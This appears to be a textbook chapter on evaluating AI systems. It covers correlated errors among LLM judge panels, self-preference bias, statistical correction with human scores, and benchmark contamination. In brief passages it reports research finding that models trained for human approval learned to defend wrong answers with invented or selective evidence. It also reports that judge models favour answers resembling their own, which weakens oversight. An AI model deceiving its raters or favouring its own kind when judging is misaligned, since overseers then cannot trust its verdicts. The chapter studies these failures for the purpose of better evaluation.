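| Panel, votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Panel, Dawid–Skene method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
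| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without using the right answers. Neither this method nor weighting judges by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

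Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the outputs barely changed the number of effective votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9.

Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled human labels, and estimated that these panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The draws for any given item are independent, so the panels fall short of ten effective votes only because people disagree about some items, and on those items a random label often differs from the majority. Some of the AI judges' shared error probably has the same cause. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the AI judges had only 2.7 effective votes.

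All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may give different figures. Using more judges did not change the result much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three datasets and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They raised the accuracy of panels of five or seven by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

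### Is a panel better than its best member?

In Kohli's study, the best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and clearly better elsewhere. This seems to conflict with the 2024 result. Verga and colleagues compared their panel with GPT-4 and with each of its members, although Kohli attributes the difference to their comparing it with the average judge. They measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On three question-answering datasets, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, and its best member scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873.

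The two studies are therefore compatible. In the 2024 tests, the panel was about as good as its best member and better than GPT-4. GPT-4's low score depended partly on the prompt. On one dataset, telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Haiku was the best judge on two of the three datasets and Command R on the third, but Kohli needed the human labels to identify them. A panel can also outperform all its members even when it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge set-ups had only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge.

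Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. In *SynthAVE*, error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt. But in Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

### When two models give the same wrong answer

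Models also share errors when they aren't acting as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

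Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. If this trend continues, replacing every judge with a better one could make each verdict more accurate but the judges' errors more alike.

Shared wrong answers also inflate scores when a judge grades by comparing a model's answers with its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%. Both are right on 55% and both are wrong on 15%. If they agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge gives the model a score of

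55% + 0.60 × 15% = 64%

which is 4 points too high. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a right answer that differs from its own wrong one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when judges graded written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

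A judge that prefers its own model family's answers may be biased, or those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same four families, though no judge graded its own answers. It measured bias by comparing how much support the same family's answers got from different judges. Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Measuring only whether a judge supported its own family more than the others gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

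*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also reports this effect on medical questions. Judges ranked eight answers to each question, and judges from the same model family as an answer's author placed it 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. That figure includes judges ranking their own answers.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

Four explanations are common, and they call for different remedies.

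**Ambiguous or wrong labels.** If the official label is wrong, all the judges that give the right answer appear to share an error. Fixing the labels corrects this, but would not remove most of the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. The models tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. An audit found possible errors in 5.5% of the reference answers, and removing those questions changed the shared error by only about 5%.

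*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids ambiguous labels by using 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but these figures overstate the models' shared bias. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always say 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no bias in common.

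Judges may fail together because some items are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, adding an estimate of each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, so a question that misleads every model because of similar training also counts as difficult. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost independent, but a correlation among them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models.

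A unanimous wrong verdict is just as harmful to someone using a panel whether or not the item was hard. The cause of the error matters when choosing another grader, though, because an item that is hard for language models may be easy for a person or a program.

**Judges may share style preferences.** *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared five judge models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Ratings of whether the language was acceptable had an average correlation of 0.36 between pairs of judges, the same as between pairs of people, but only 0.21 between judges and people. For ratings of whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people. Averaging more judges moved the scores toward the judges' shared preference rather than the human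 one.

Part of this preference may be for familiar text. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Adding predictability to their statistical model reduced the estimated family bias by 61%, although they caution that the reduction does not prove predictability causes the bias.

AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so their models may learn the same misconceptions. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because these studies compare existing models, which differ in many ways. Goel and colleagues note that showing causation would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

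Letting models discuss their answers doesn't remove the errors they share. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of models debate for three rounds, disagreement within the teams fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed.

### Estimating when agreement is untrustworthy

An evaluator can test whether a panel's errors coincide without knowing why they do. One check is to compare the judges' agreement with each other to their agreement with known answers. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on real users. Pairs of judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either judge agreed with the real results.

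Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, turn this idea into a procedure for panels that decide whether factual claims are true. The evaluator first gives the judges a set of false claims without any sources and records which ones each judge accepts. JuryProbe then calculates the average correlation between the judges' mistakes and a ratio:

how often all the judges accept the same false claim / how often they would if their errors were independent

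It flags the panel if the correlation is above 0.15, the ratio is above 1.5 and the result of a statistical test is significant at the 5% level. The flag applies to a whole panel and a type of claim, rather than to individual claims. The judges on a flagged panel then use a trusted source to recheck every claim that the majority accepted.

The main experiments used three small judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) and claims in which the researchers had changed a number or a name. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the changed-number claims that GPT-4o could recognise as false, about three times the share expected if their errors were independent. JuryProbe flagged the panel in every test of both types of claim. Rechecking reduced the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to zero for numbers and from 11.9% to zero for names. Rechecking only the claims on which the judges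 disagreed still let through 20.1% for numbers and 3.5% for names, because it missed the claims that all three judges got wrong.

When a panel is flagged, the procedure rechecks every accepted claim against sources, so the improvement comes from the sources. The statistics only help the evaluator decide whether using sources is worth the extra work. The procedure also never rechecks rejected claims. In the number experiment, it accepted only 58% of true claims, while checking every claim against sources accepted all of them. Checking every claim took about twice as many source-based verdicts, but it made the first round of judging without sources unnecessary.

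These sources came from the benchmark itself and directly contradicted the false claims. Zhou and Lin also tried a basic keyword search on a set of scientific claims. The share of false claims accepted fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 60% to about 30%. An evaluator also has to repeat the test when the claims change. In one test, JuryProbe did not flag a panel on self-contradictory claims, but the panel accepted 43% of false claims after the researchers switched to false claims with changed numbers.

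### Graders that differ in kind

A grader can work differently from a judge model and still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments of essays, dialogues and other texts. The decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing any reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, which is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model, the figures were 87% and 48%. Some of these shared errors may reflect unstated habits of the human raters who supplied the labels.

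A grader is a different kind of judge when its verdict depends on evidence that the other judges don't use. For example, running a program shows what it does, however convincing the code looks. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) contrasts graders that run code with graders that only read it. The first kind needs a working environment and can give brittle results, while surface style can bias the second. These weaknesses have different causes, so passing one grader of each kind is better evidence that a solution is correct than passing two that only read the code.

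But as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out, the verdict from running code is only as reliable as the tests. Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found many tests that rejected valid solutions. And if a language model writes the tests, a judge model that misreads the task in the same way could make the same errors as the tests.

Having the same judges check sources also changes the evidence they use. Source checking works best on errors that the source can contradict, but it can also introduce errors. In Zhou and Lin's study, judges deciding by majority vote accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory false claims without sources and 13.8% with them.

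A proof checker has perhaps the least in common with a judge model. It tests whether each step follows from fixed logical rules, so fluent writing cannot influence it. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what its author meant. Jo and colleagues published versions of their proofs for Lean, a proof checker. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) recommends formal proof for high-stakes uses, along with running code and observing its real effects, such as whether a file is gone.

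By the effective-number formula, with Kohli's error correlation of 0.39, a tenth judge of the same kind would raise the nine-judge panel from 2.18 effective votes to only 2.21. A grader with equally large but independent errors would raise it to 2.6 if it had one vote among ten. If the evaluator first averaged the nine judges, then weighted that average and the new grader by their precision, the panel would have 3.2 effective votes.

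## How should automated and human scoring be combined?

Human scoring is the usual alternative to a panel of judge models, but it costs far more than automatic scoring, so an evaluator often has automatic scores for every item and human scores for only a few hundred. Those human scores can be used to correct the automatic ones, but only for mistakes that the people don't make too.

### Which errors do people and machines share?

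| Grader | Common errors | Who is likely to share them |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and exact-match rules | Rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form; missing faults that no test covers | Anyone who grades from the same answer key |
| Judge models | Favouring answers that are long, confident, full of references or listed first; overlooking bad reasoning behind a right answer | Lay raters and, to some extent, experts |
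| Lay raters | Favouring answers that are long, confident or agreeable; missing technical mistakes | Judge models |
| Experts | Applying different personal standards; following a bad rubric | Any grader with the same rubric |

The entries for judge models largely follow the lists of known biases in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The second paper also cites an experiment in which fake references and rich formatting influenced both people and judge models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes research in which models trained to win human approval learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

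Judges tend to have these preferences more strongly than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 lay raters and three judge models rate the same models' answers. The judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people rated two answers as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that judges preferred sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about 50% of the time.

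An LLM judge's preference for longer answers isn't always an error. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of length from a judge's scores for machine-written summaries. The judge's success rate at finding the summaries people had rated best then fell from 0.52 to 0.43, because people had also preferred longer ones. The longer summaries may have been better, or the people may have had the same bias as the judge. The same uncertainty applies to expert ratings. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared answers from four AI systems, and each system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one.

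A flawed rubric can also cause human and model graders to make the same errors. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to cyberattacks, a security expert and three judge models graded the same work against a rubric of concrete checkpoints. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. This agreement is good evidence that the models applied the rubric correctly, but it can't show whether the rubric rewards the right things, because the expert used it too.

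Finally, the "human" scores may come from a language model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same survey on two sites where researchers recruit paid participants. It flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk as using language models. Each group had only about 50 people, and they were answering a survey rather than grading, but raters on the same sites could easily use language models too.

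### Correcting an automatic score

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines many automatic scores with a few human ones. The evaluator takes the judge's average over a large set of items, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a smaller random sample:

estimate = mean judge score on N items + mean of (human score − judge score) on n other items

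If the human scores are correct, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Its variance is

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

Suppose an automated judge passes 72% of a model's answers to 10,000 questions. People and the judge then both score the model's answers to another 400 questions drawn at random from the same source.

| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
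| Judge passes | 248 | 40 |
| Judge fails | 20 | 92 |

The judge scored 40 answers too high and 20 too low, so its average score was 20/400, or 5 percentage points, too high. The corrected estimate is 72 − 5 = 67%.

The difference between the scores is −1 on 40 answers, +1 on 20 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 60/400 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The variance of the judge's own verdicts is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The standard error is then

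√(0.2016/10,000 + 0.1475/400) = 2.0 points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 71%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 human scores, so having the judge grade a million more answers would reduce the error only to 1.9 points.

With the human scores alone, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and the evaluator would need about 570 human scores to reduce it to 2.0. A refined version of the method averages the corrected estimate with the human-only one, using the weights that minimise the variance. Here it gives the corrected estimate 66% of the weight and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points, which would take about 680 human scores without the judge.

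The correction removes only errors that people don't share. If people also score this model 3 points too high because its answers are long, the estimate stays at 67% when it should be 64%. If a fifth of the human scores secretly come from a model that gives the same verdicts as the judge, the measured difference shrinks from 5 points to 4 and the estimate rises to 68%. The confidence interval doesn't reflect either problem.

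An evaluator also can't assume that the judge is 5 points too generous to every model. In the example, the judge passed 92.5% of the right answers and failed 69.7% of the wrong ones. If it does the same for a better model whose true score is 90%, it will pass

0.90 × 0.925 + 0.10 × 0.303 = 86.3%

which is 3.7 points too low. Subtracting another 5 points would make the error worse.

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the two rates to estimate the true score from the judge's score. It would give the right answer for both models if the rates were the same for both, but they can differ widely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality as the sum of the two rates minus one, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 12B.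 In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same rates for both models confidently identified the wrong model as the better one. Collecting some human scores for each model is therefore safer.

### How many human scores can a judge save?

If the judge's scores cost nothing, the fraction of human scores it saves depends only on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. Reaching a given precision with the judge takes 1 − ρ² times as many human scores as without it. In the example, ρ is 0.65, so the judge can save at most 42% of the human scores.

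Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than this under the same conditions. They also proved that

if 50% ≤ agreement between judge and humans ≤ the model's true score, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

so the judge can save at most half of the human scores. On questions with two possible answers, the agreement rate is the judge's own accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model.

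The theorem doesn't apply to the example because the judge agrees with people on 85% of answers, which is higher than the model's score of 67%. Now suppose the model's true score is 90% and the judge still agrees with people on 85% of answers, wrongly failing 10 out of 100 and wrongly passing 5. Then ρ² is only 0.11, so using the judge can reduce the number of human scores needed by at most 11%. Of the 15 answers the judge fails, 10 are correct, so its verdicts are not much help in finding the model's mistakes.

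The proof assumes that scores are pass or fail, that the evaluator picks items for human scoring uniformly at random, and that the method doesn't use the content of individual items. Dorner and colleagues showed that, under a similar condition, the same limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on how much human scoring it can save rises to three-quarters.

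In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, pass-or-fail verdicts saved less than half of the human scores, and often far less, except when the strongest judges graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. More recently, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68.3% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If each answer is equally likely to win and the judge's errors are symmetrical, ρ is 2 × 0.683 − 1, or about 0.37, and the judge can save only 13% of the human scores.

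These results matter most for a newly released frontier model, because there may be no better model to judge it. An evaluator who would need 1,000 expert scores without a judge should then expect to need at least 500 with one. The exception is work that is much easier to grade than to do. For example, a judge given a trusted source may spot a false claim in an answer it couldn't have written. The limit also applies to human raters, so if lay raters are less accurate than the model, their scores can't replace many of the experts' scores.

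### Tests compared with maintainers

METR has twice compared automatic tests with human review of the same code. Its *Research Update* (2025) used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, with a confidence interval of ±19 points because there were so few tasks. METR's reviewers examined 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none could be merged without more work.

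Four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests, but one of them still had incorrect core functionality. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with the 1.3 hours that the maintainers had needed for an average task. Solutions that failed the tests had documentation and formatting problems about as often, so passing the tests was hardly any evidence of good documentation or formatting.

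METR (2026) repeated the comparison with a larger sample and real maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches were written by humans and which by AI.

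They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get 50%. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates still averaged 24.2 points below their test scores, and about half of the patches that had passed the tests would have been rejected. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The 68% comes from so few patches that its standard error is about 7 points, and METR's confidence intervals leave out this error.

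Some of the most common complaints about the patches that passed were about style, but others were that a patch broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

The study gives much less information about what the maintainers missed. METR told them the patches had passed automatic tests, which may have made them less likely to look for bugs, and they didn't have the automatic checks they normally use. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so the human score couldn't be higher than the test score. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. This suggests that the tests rarely reject valid patches, but with 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro did find overly strict tests, and it noted similar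 cases in SWE-bench Verified.

Part of the 24-point gap exists because the test results and the maintainers' decisions measure different things, not because the tests are wrong. A patch with an unusual style can still fix the bug. The maintainers' complaints about style matter a lot for a claim that a model's code is ready to use, but are irrelevant to a claim that it can fix bugs. An average of the two scores would measure neither readiness nor the ability to fix bugs. An evaluator who cares about readiness could instead use prediction-powered inference, with the maintainers' decision as the human score and the test result as the automatic one. Maintainers would then have to review a random sample that includes patches that failed the tests. The gap may also be different for current models, since the newest model in the study came out in September 2025.

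### Which items should people check?

Items on which automatic graders disagree contain more mistakes, so sending only those items to people works well for finding faults but poorly for estimating a score.

Suppose the judge from the earlier example disagrees with a second automatic grader on 2,000 of the 10,000 items. On these, the judge wrongly passes 700 answers and wrongly fails 300, so its pass rate is 20 percentage points too high. On the other 8,000 items, it wrongly passes 300 and wrongly fails 200, so its pass rate is 1.25 points too high. Its overall bias is (400 + 100)/10,000, or 5 points, as before.

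| What people review | How the evaluator uses it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all items | Subtract 5 points | 67% |
| Disagreements only | Subtract 20 points from the whole score | 52% |
| Disagreements only | Correct those items and trust the rest | 68% |
| Random samples of both groups | Correct each group, then weight it by its size | 67% |

Trusting the agreements adds only 1 point of error here, all of it from mistakes that both graders make. The error would be larger if the graders were more alike. People have to check some of the agreements to find these mistakes.

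Sampling both groups can also be more precise. With 200 human scores in each group, the standard error is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for 400 scores spread over all the items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly divides the human scores between types of response to narrow the confidence interval.

A random sample may contain too few faults to show whether a judge can detect them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) validated a judge on 105 responses that the researchers had selected before seeing any of its verdicts. The judge agreed with the researchers on whether 102 of the responses described things faithfully, but it had passed all 105, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate. The researchers also collected a separate challenge sample. Using both samples is sensible as long as the evaluator calculates the score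 from the random sample alone.

### When experts disagree

Human scores are noisy too, so an automated judge's agreement with people means little unless the evaluator also knows how well people agree with each other. Several 2026 studies report both. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced each one. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, and an automated judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time.

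An automated judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no better than an expert. Suppose each expert independently prefers the more popular report in a pair 70% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, but a judge that always chooses the more popular report agrees with each expert on 70%. The judge's agreement is higher because its verdicts are less noisy, but if most experts are wrong for the same reason, the judge will be wrong too.

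He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found that the usual way of comparing automated judges with people exaggerates how good the judges are. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with the median of several human ratings, and compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favors the judge, because the median removes much of the individual raters' noise. A fairer comparison measures how well each person agrees with the median of the others.

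They applied this to 400 descriptions of code changes, which six people had rated for how well they explained the reason for the change. Agreement is 1 when perfect and 0 when no better than chance. GPT-4's agreement with the median of the six people's ratings was 0.75, lower than the 0.78 between one person and the median of the other five. GPT-4 had seemed better than a person because the six people's agreement with each other was 0.69. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) had agreement of only 0.60 to 0.64.

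Selecting items on which people disagree also gives an automated judge a false advantage. On code summaries that three people had all rated differently, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than a person at agreeing with the median. He et al. then put one human rater in the judge's place and used the other two to select the disputed summaries. The human "judge" had an even larger advantage than GPT-4-turbo. This happens because people whose disagreement is used to select the items will always look inconsistent on them.

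The study by Feng and colleagues shows why noisy experts can still be useful. In it, 149 physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool whose users had supplied the main set of questions. The physicians made 1,156 comparisons in their own specialties. Two physicians who saw the same pair of answers agreed about 75% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 to 0.38.

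The three general models then judged the same pairs. Like the physicians, they generally put OpenEvidence first. But the correlation between their rankings and the physicians' was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude, 0.47 for Gemini and −0.07 for a panel of all three. These figures are rough because there were only four systems to rank. GPT-5.5 also rated its own answers highly, while the physicians ranked them last on all five criteria. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons largely removes differences between individual physicians, but it doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own answers.

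Blind scoring helps keep errors separate. Feng and colleagues hid the systems' names and randomised the order of the answers, and the expert in *SecRespond* graded without seeing the judges' scores. A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may accept it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

If two experts disagree, the evaluator should find out why before choosing a label. When one of them has missed a fact, a third expert can settle the matter by checking the source or running the code. When both have applied the rubric reasonably, there may be no single right answer, and it is better to keep both scores than to force a consensus. The disagreement may also come from vague wording in the rubric. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, rewrote a rubric so that graders could count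 specific things, and disagreement among strong judge models fell by 85%. A weak judge barely improved, so its problem was not the rubric. Experts should record their scores before discussing them, because discussion can end a disagreement without removing a shared error, as it can with judge models.

With a fixed budget, scoring 400 items once is usually better than scoring 200 items twice. If the variance between items is v and the variance from a rater's noise is w, the variance of the average is (v + w)/400 in the first case and (v + w/2)/200, or (2v + w)/400, in the second. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so the evaluator should divide the items among several people, because a single rater might be consistently strict. A second score for perhaps 50 of the items is enough for a rough measure of how much the raters disagree.

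## What do fresh tasks add to a fixed test set?

Fixed tasks stay the same across models and time, which makes it easy to compare this year's models with last year's. Their main weakness is that once they are public, their answers can leak into training data and developers can tune their models to them. A model trained on the answers gets a misleading score even if the grading is perfect.

Fresh tasks, written or collected after the tested model has finished training, are much harder to memorise. But their difficulty varies from one set to the next, nobody has had long to check them, and there are often few of them. SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard that collects new coding tasks every month, had only 57 for February.

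### Fresh, private and generated tasks

An evaluator can also prevent memorisation by keeping tasks private or by having software generate new ones.

| Kind of task | Errors it reduces | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Memorised answers | Uneven difficulty; faulty tasks; tuning to the type of task |
| Private | Memorised answers; answers found online | Tuning through repeated scores; faults that outsiders can't check |
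| Generated | Memorised answers; bad luck from having too few tasks | Patterns that run through all the tasks; the generator's mistakes |

A recently dated task may still closely resemble an older one. *CoArena* (2026), a design for comparing AI agents on user-submitted tasks, requires each task to be newer than both agents' training data and screens out near-copies of older public tasks. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found that similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, were already online. These were mostly easier problems and made little difference to the results.

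A private test set works only while it stays secret, and every test of a company's model over the internet sends the questions to that company. Generated tasks have a different weakness, which is that they may follow patterns that help a model guess. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three frontier models could guess missing parts of newly generated problems. The results suggested less contamination than in existing benchmarks, but some problems seemed to follow such a pattern.

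None of these methods stops developers from training for a type of task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes a set of tasks from the recipe that produces it. LiveBench, for example, regularly replaces its questions, which makes the old answers useless. But developers learn more about the recipe from each published set and can train on thousands of similar tasks, which will raise scores even if the broader ability doesn't improve.

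### New tasks with old faults

A fresh test set made by the same method as an old one usually has that method's faults. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the method behind SWE-bench, so its tasks depend on the same kind of tests that OpenAI's audits often found too strict.

Badertdinov and colleagues had more than 21,000 tasks, too many to check by hand, so they trained a language model on human reviews of SWE-bench tasks to judge whether each new task's tests were fair. The model was right on 67% of the validation examples, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. In February 2026, the leaderboard began supplying the names of functions that some tests call, as SWE-Bench Pro already did.

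Suppose an evaluator expects a fixed set's score to have independent errors with standard deviations of 3 points from faults in the recipe, 4 from leaks and 1 from sampling. A fresh set made by the same recipe has the same 3-point error and, with about 130 tasks, a sampling error of 4 points. The error variances are 26 and 25, and the covariance is 9, so

error correlation = 9 / √(26 × 25) = 0.35

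Together, the two sets are equivalent to about 1.5 independent measures. If the fresh tasks were created by a new method with unrelated flaws, both sets together would be equivalent to two.

### Measuring the excess drop

LiveCodeBench labels its programming problems with dates so that evaluators can select those newer than a model's training data. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a lower score on newer tasks does not by itself show that the model memorised the older ones, because the tasks themselves also differ.

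In a paired design, evaluators estimate the difference in difficulty between the fixed and fresh sets by running both on a reference model that finished training before the fixed set came out.

| | Fixed tasks | Fresh tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Reference model | 60 | 57 | 3 |

The excess drop is 15 − 3 = 12 points. If the fresh tasks are 3 points harder for both models, contamination or tuning added those 12 points to the tested model's score on the fixed tasks, which would otherwise have been about 73.

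This reading depends on the reference model being uncontaminated. A model that predates a benchmark may still have seen its source material, such as old bug fixes or past exam questions. Its score on the fixed set is then too high, which makes the excess drop too small.

A harder assumption to meet is that the fresh tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, because a reference model old enough to be clean is often much less capable. Suppose the fixed set is 60% easy, 25% medium and 15% hard tasks, and the fresh set is 57% easy, 13% medium and 30% hard. A reference model that solves only the easy tasks scores 60 on the fixed set and 57 on the fresh set. A tested model that solves the easy and medium tasks scores 85 and 70. These scores match the table, but neither model has memorised anything. Breaking the scores down by difficulty would reveal the problem, and adding a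 second reference model closer in ability to the tested one would help.

The effect of a leak can also vary with task difficulty. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks with signs of contamination from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of the top ten submissions. Their success rates fell by more than a fifth on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, but by less than a tenth on quicker ones. The same model could therefore show a larger excess drop on a harder fixed set.

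The harness and grader must also treat both sets and both models alike. For example, if the fresh tasks take longer but have the same time limit, a slow, thorough model will lose more points than a fast one.

Finally, the drop has to be larger than chance would produce. With 500 fixed tasks, 100 fresh ones and a correlation of 0.4 between the two models' results on individual tasks, the standard error of the excess drop is about 5.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 23 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 100 fresh tasks, so adding fixed tasks would barely narrow the interval.

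Even when every assumption holds, the excess drop doesn't separate the effect of memorised answers from the effect of tuning. It can also miss tuning altogether. If the fresh tasks are made the same way as the old ones, a model tuned to tasks of that kind will score too high on both sets.

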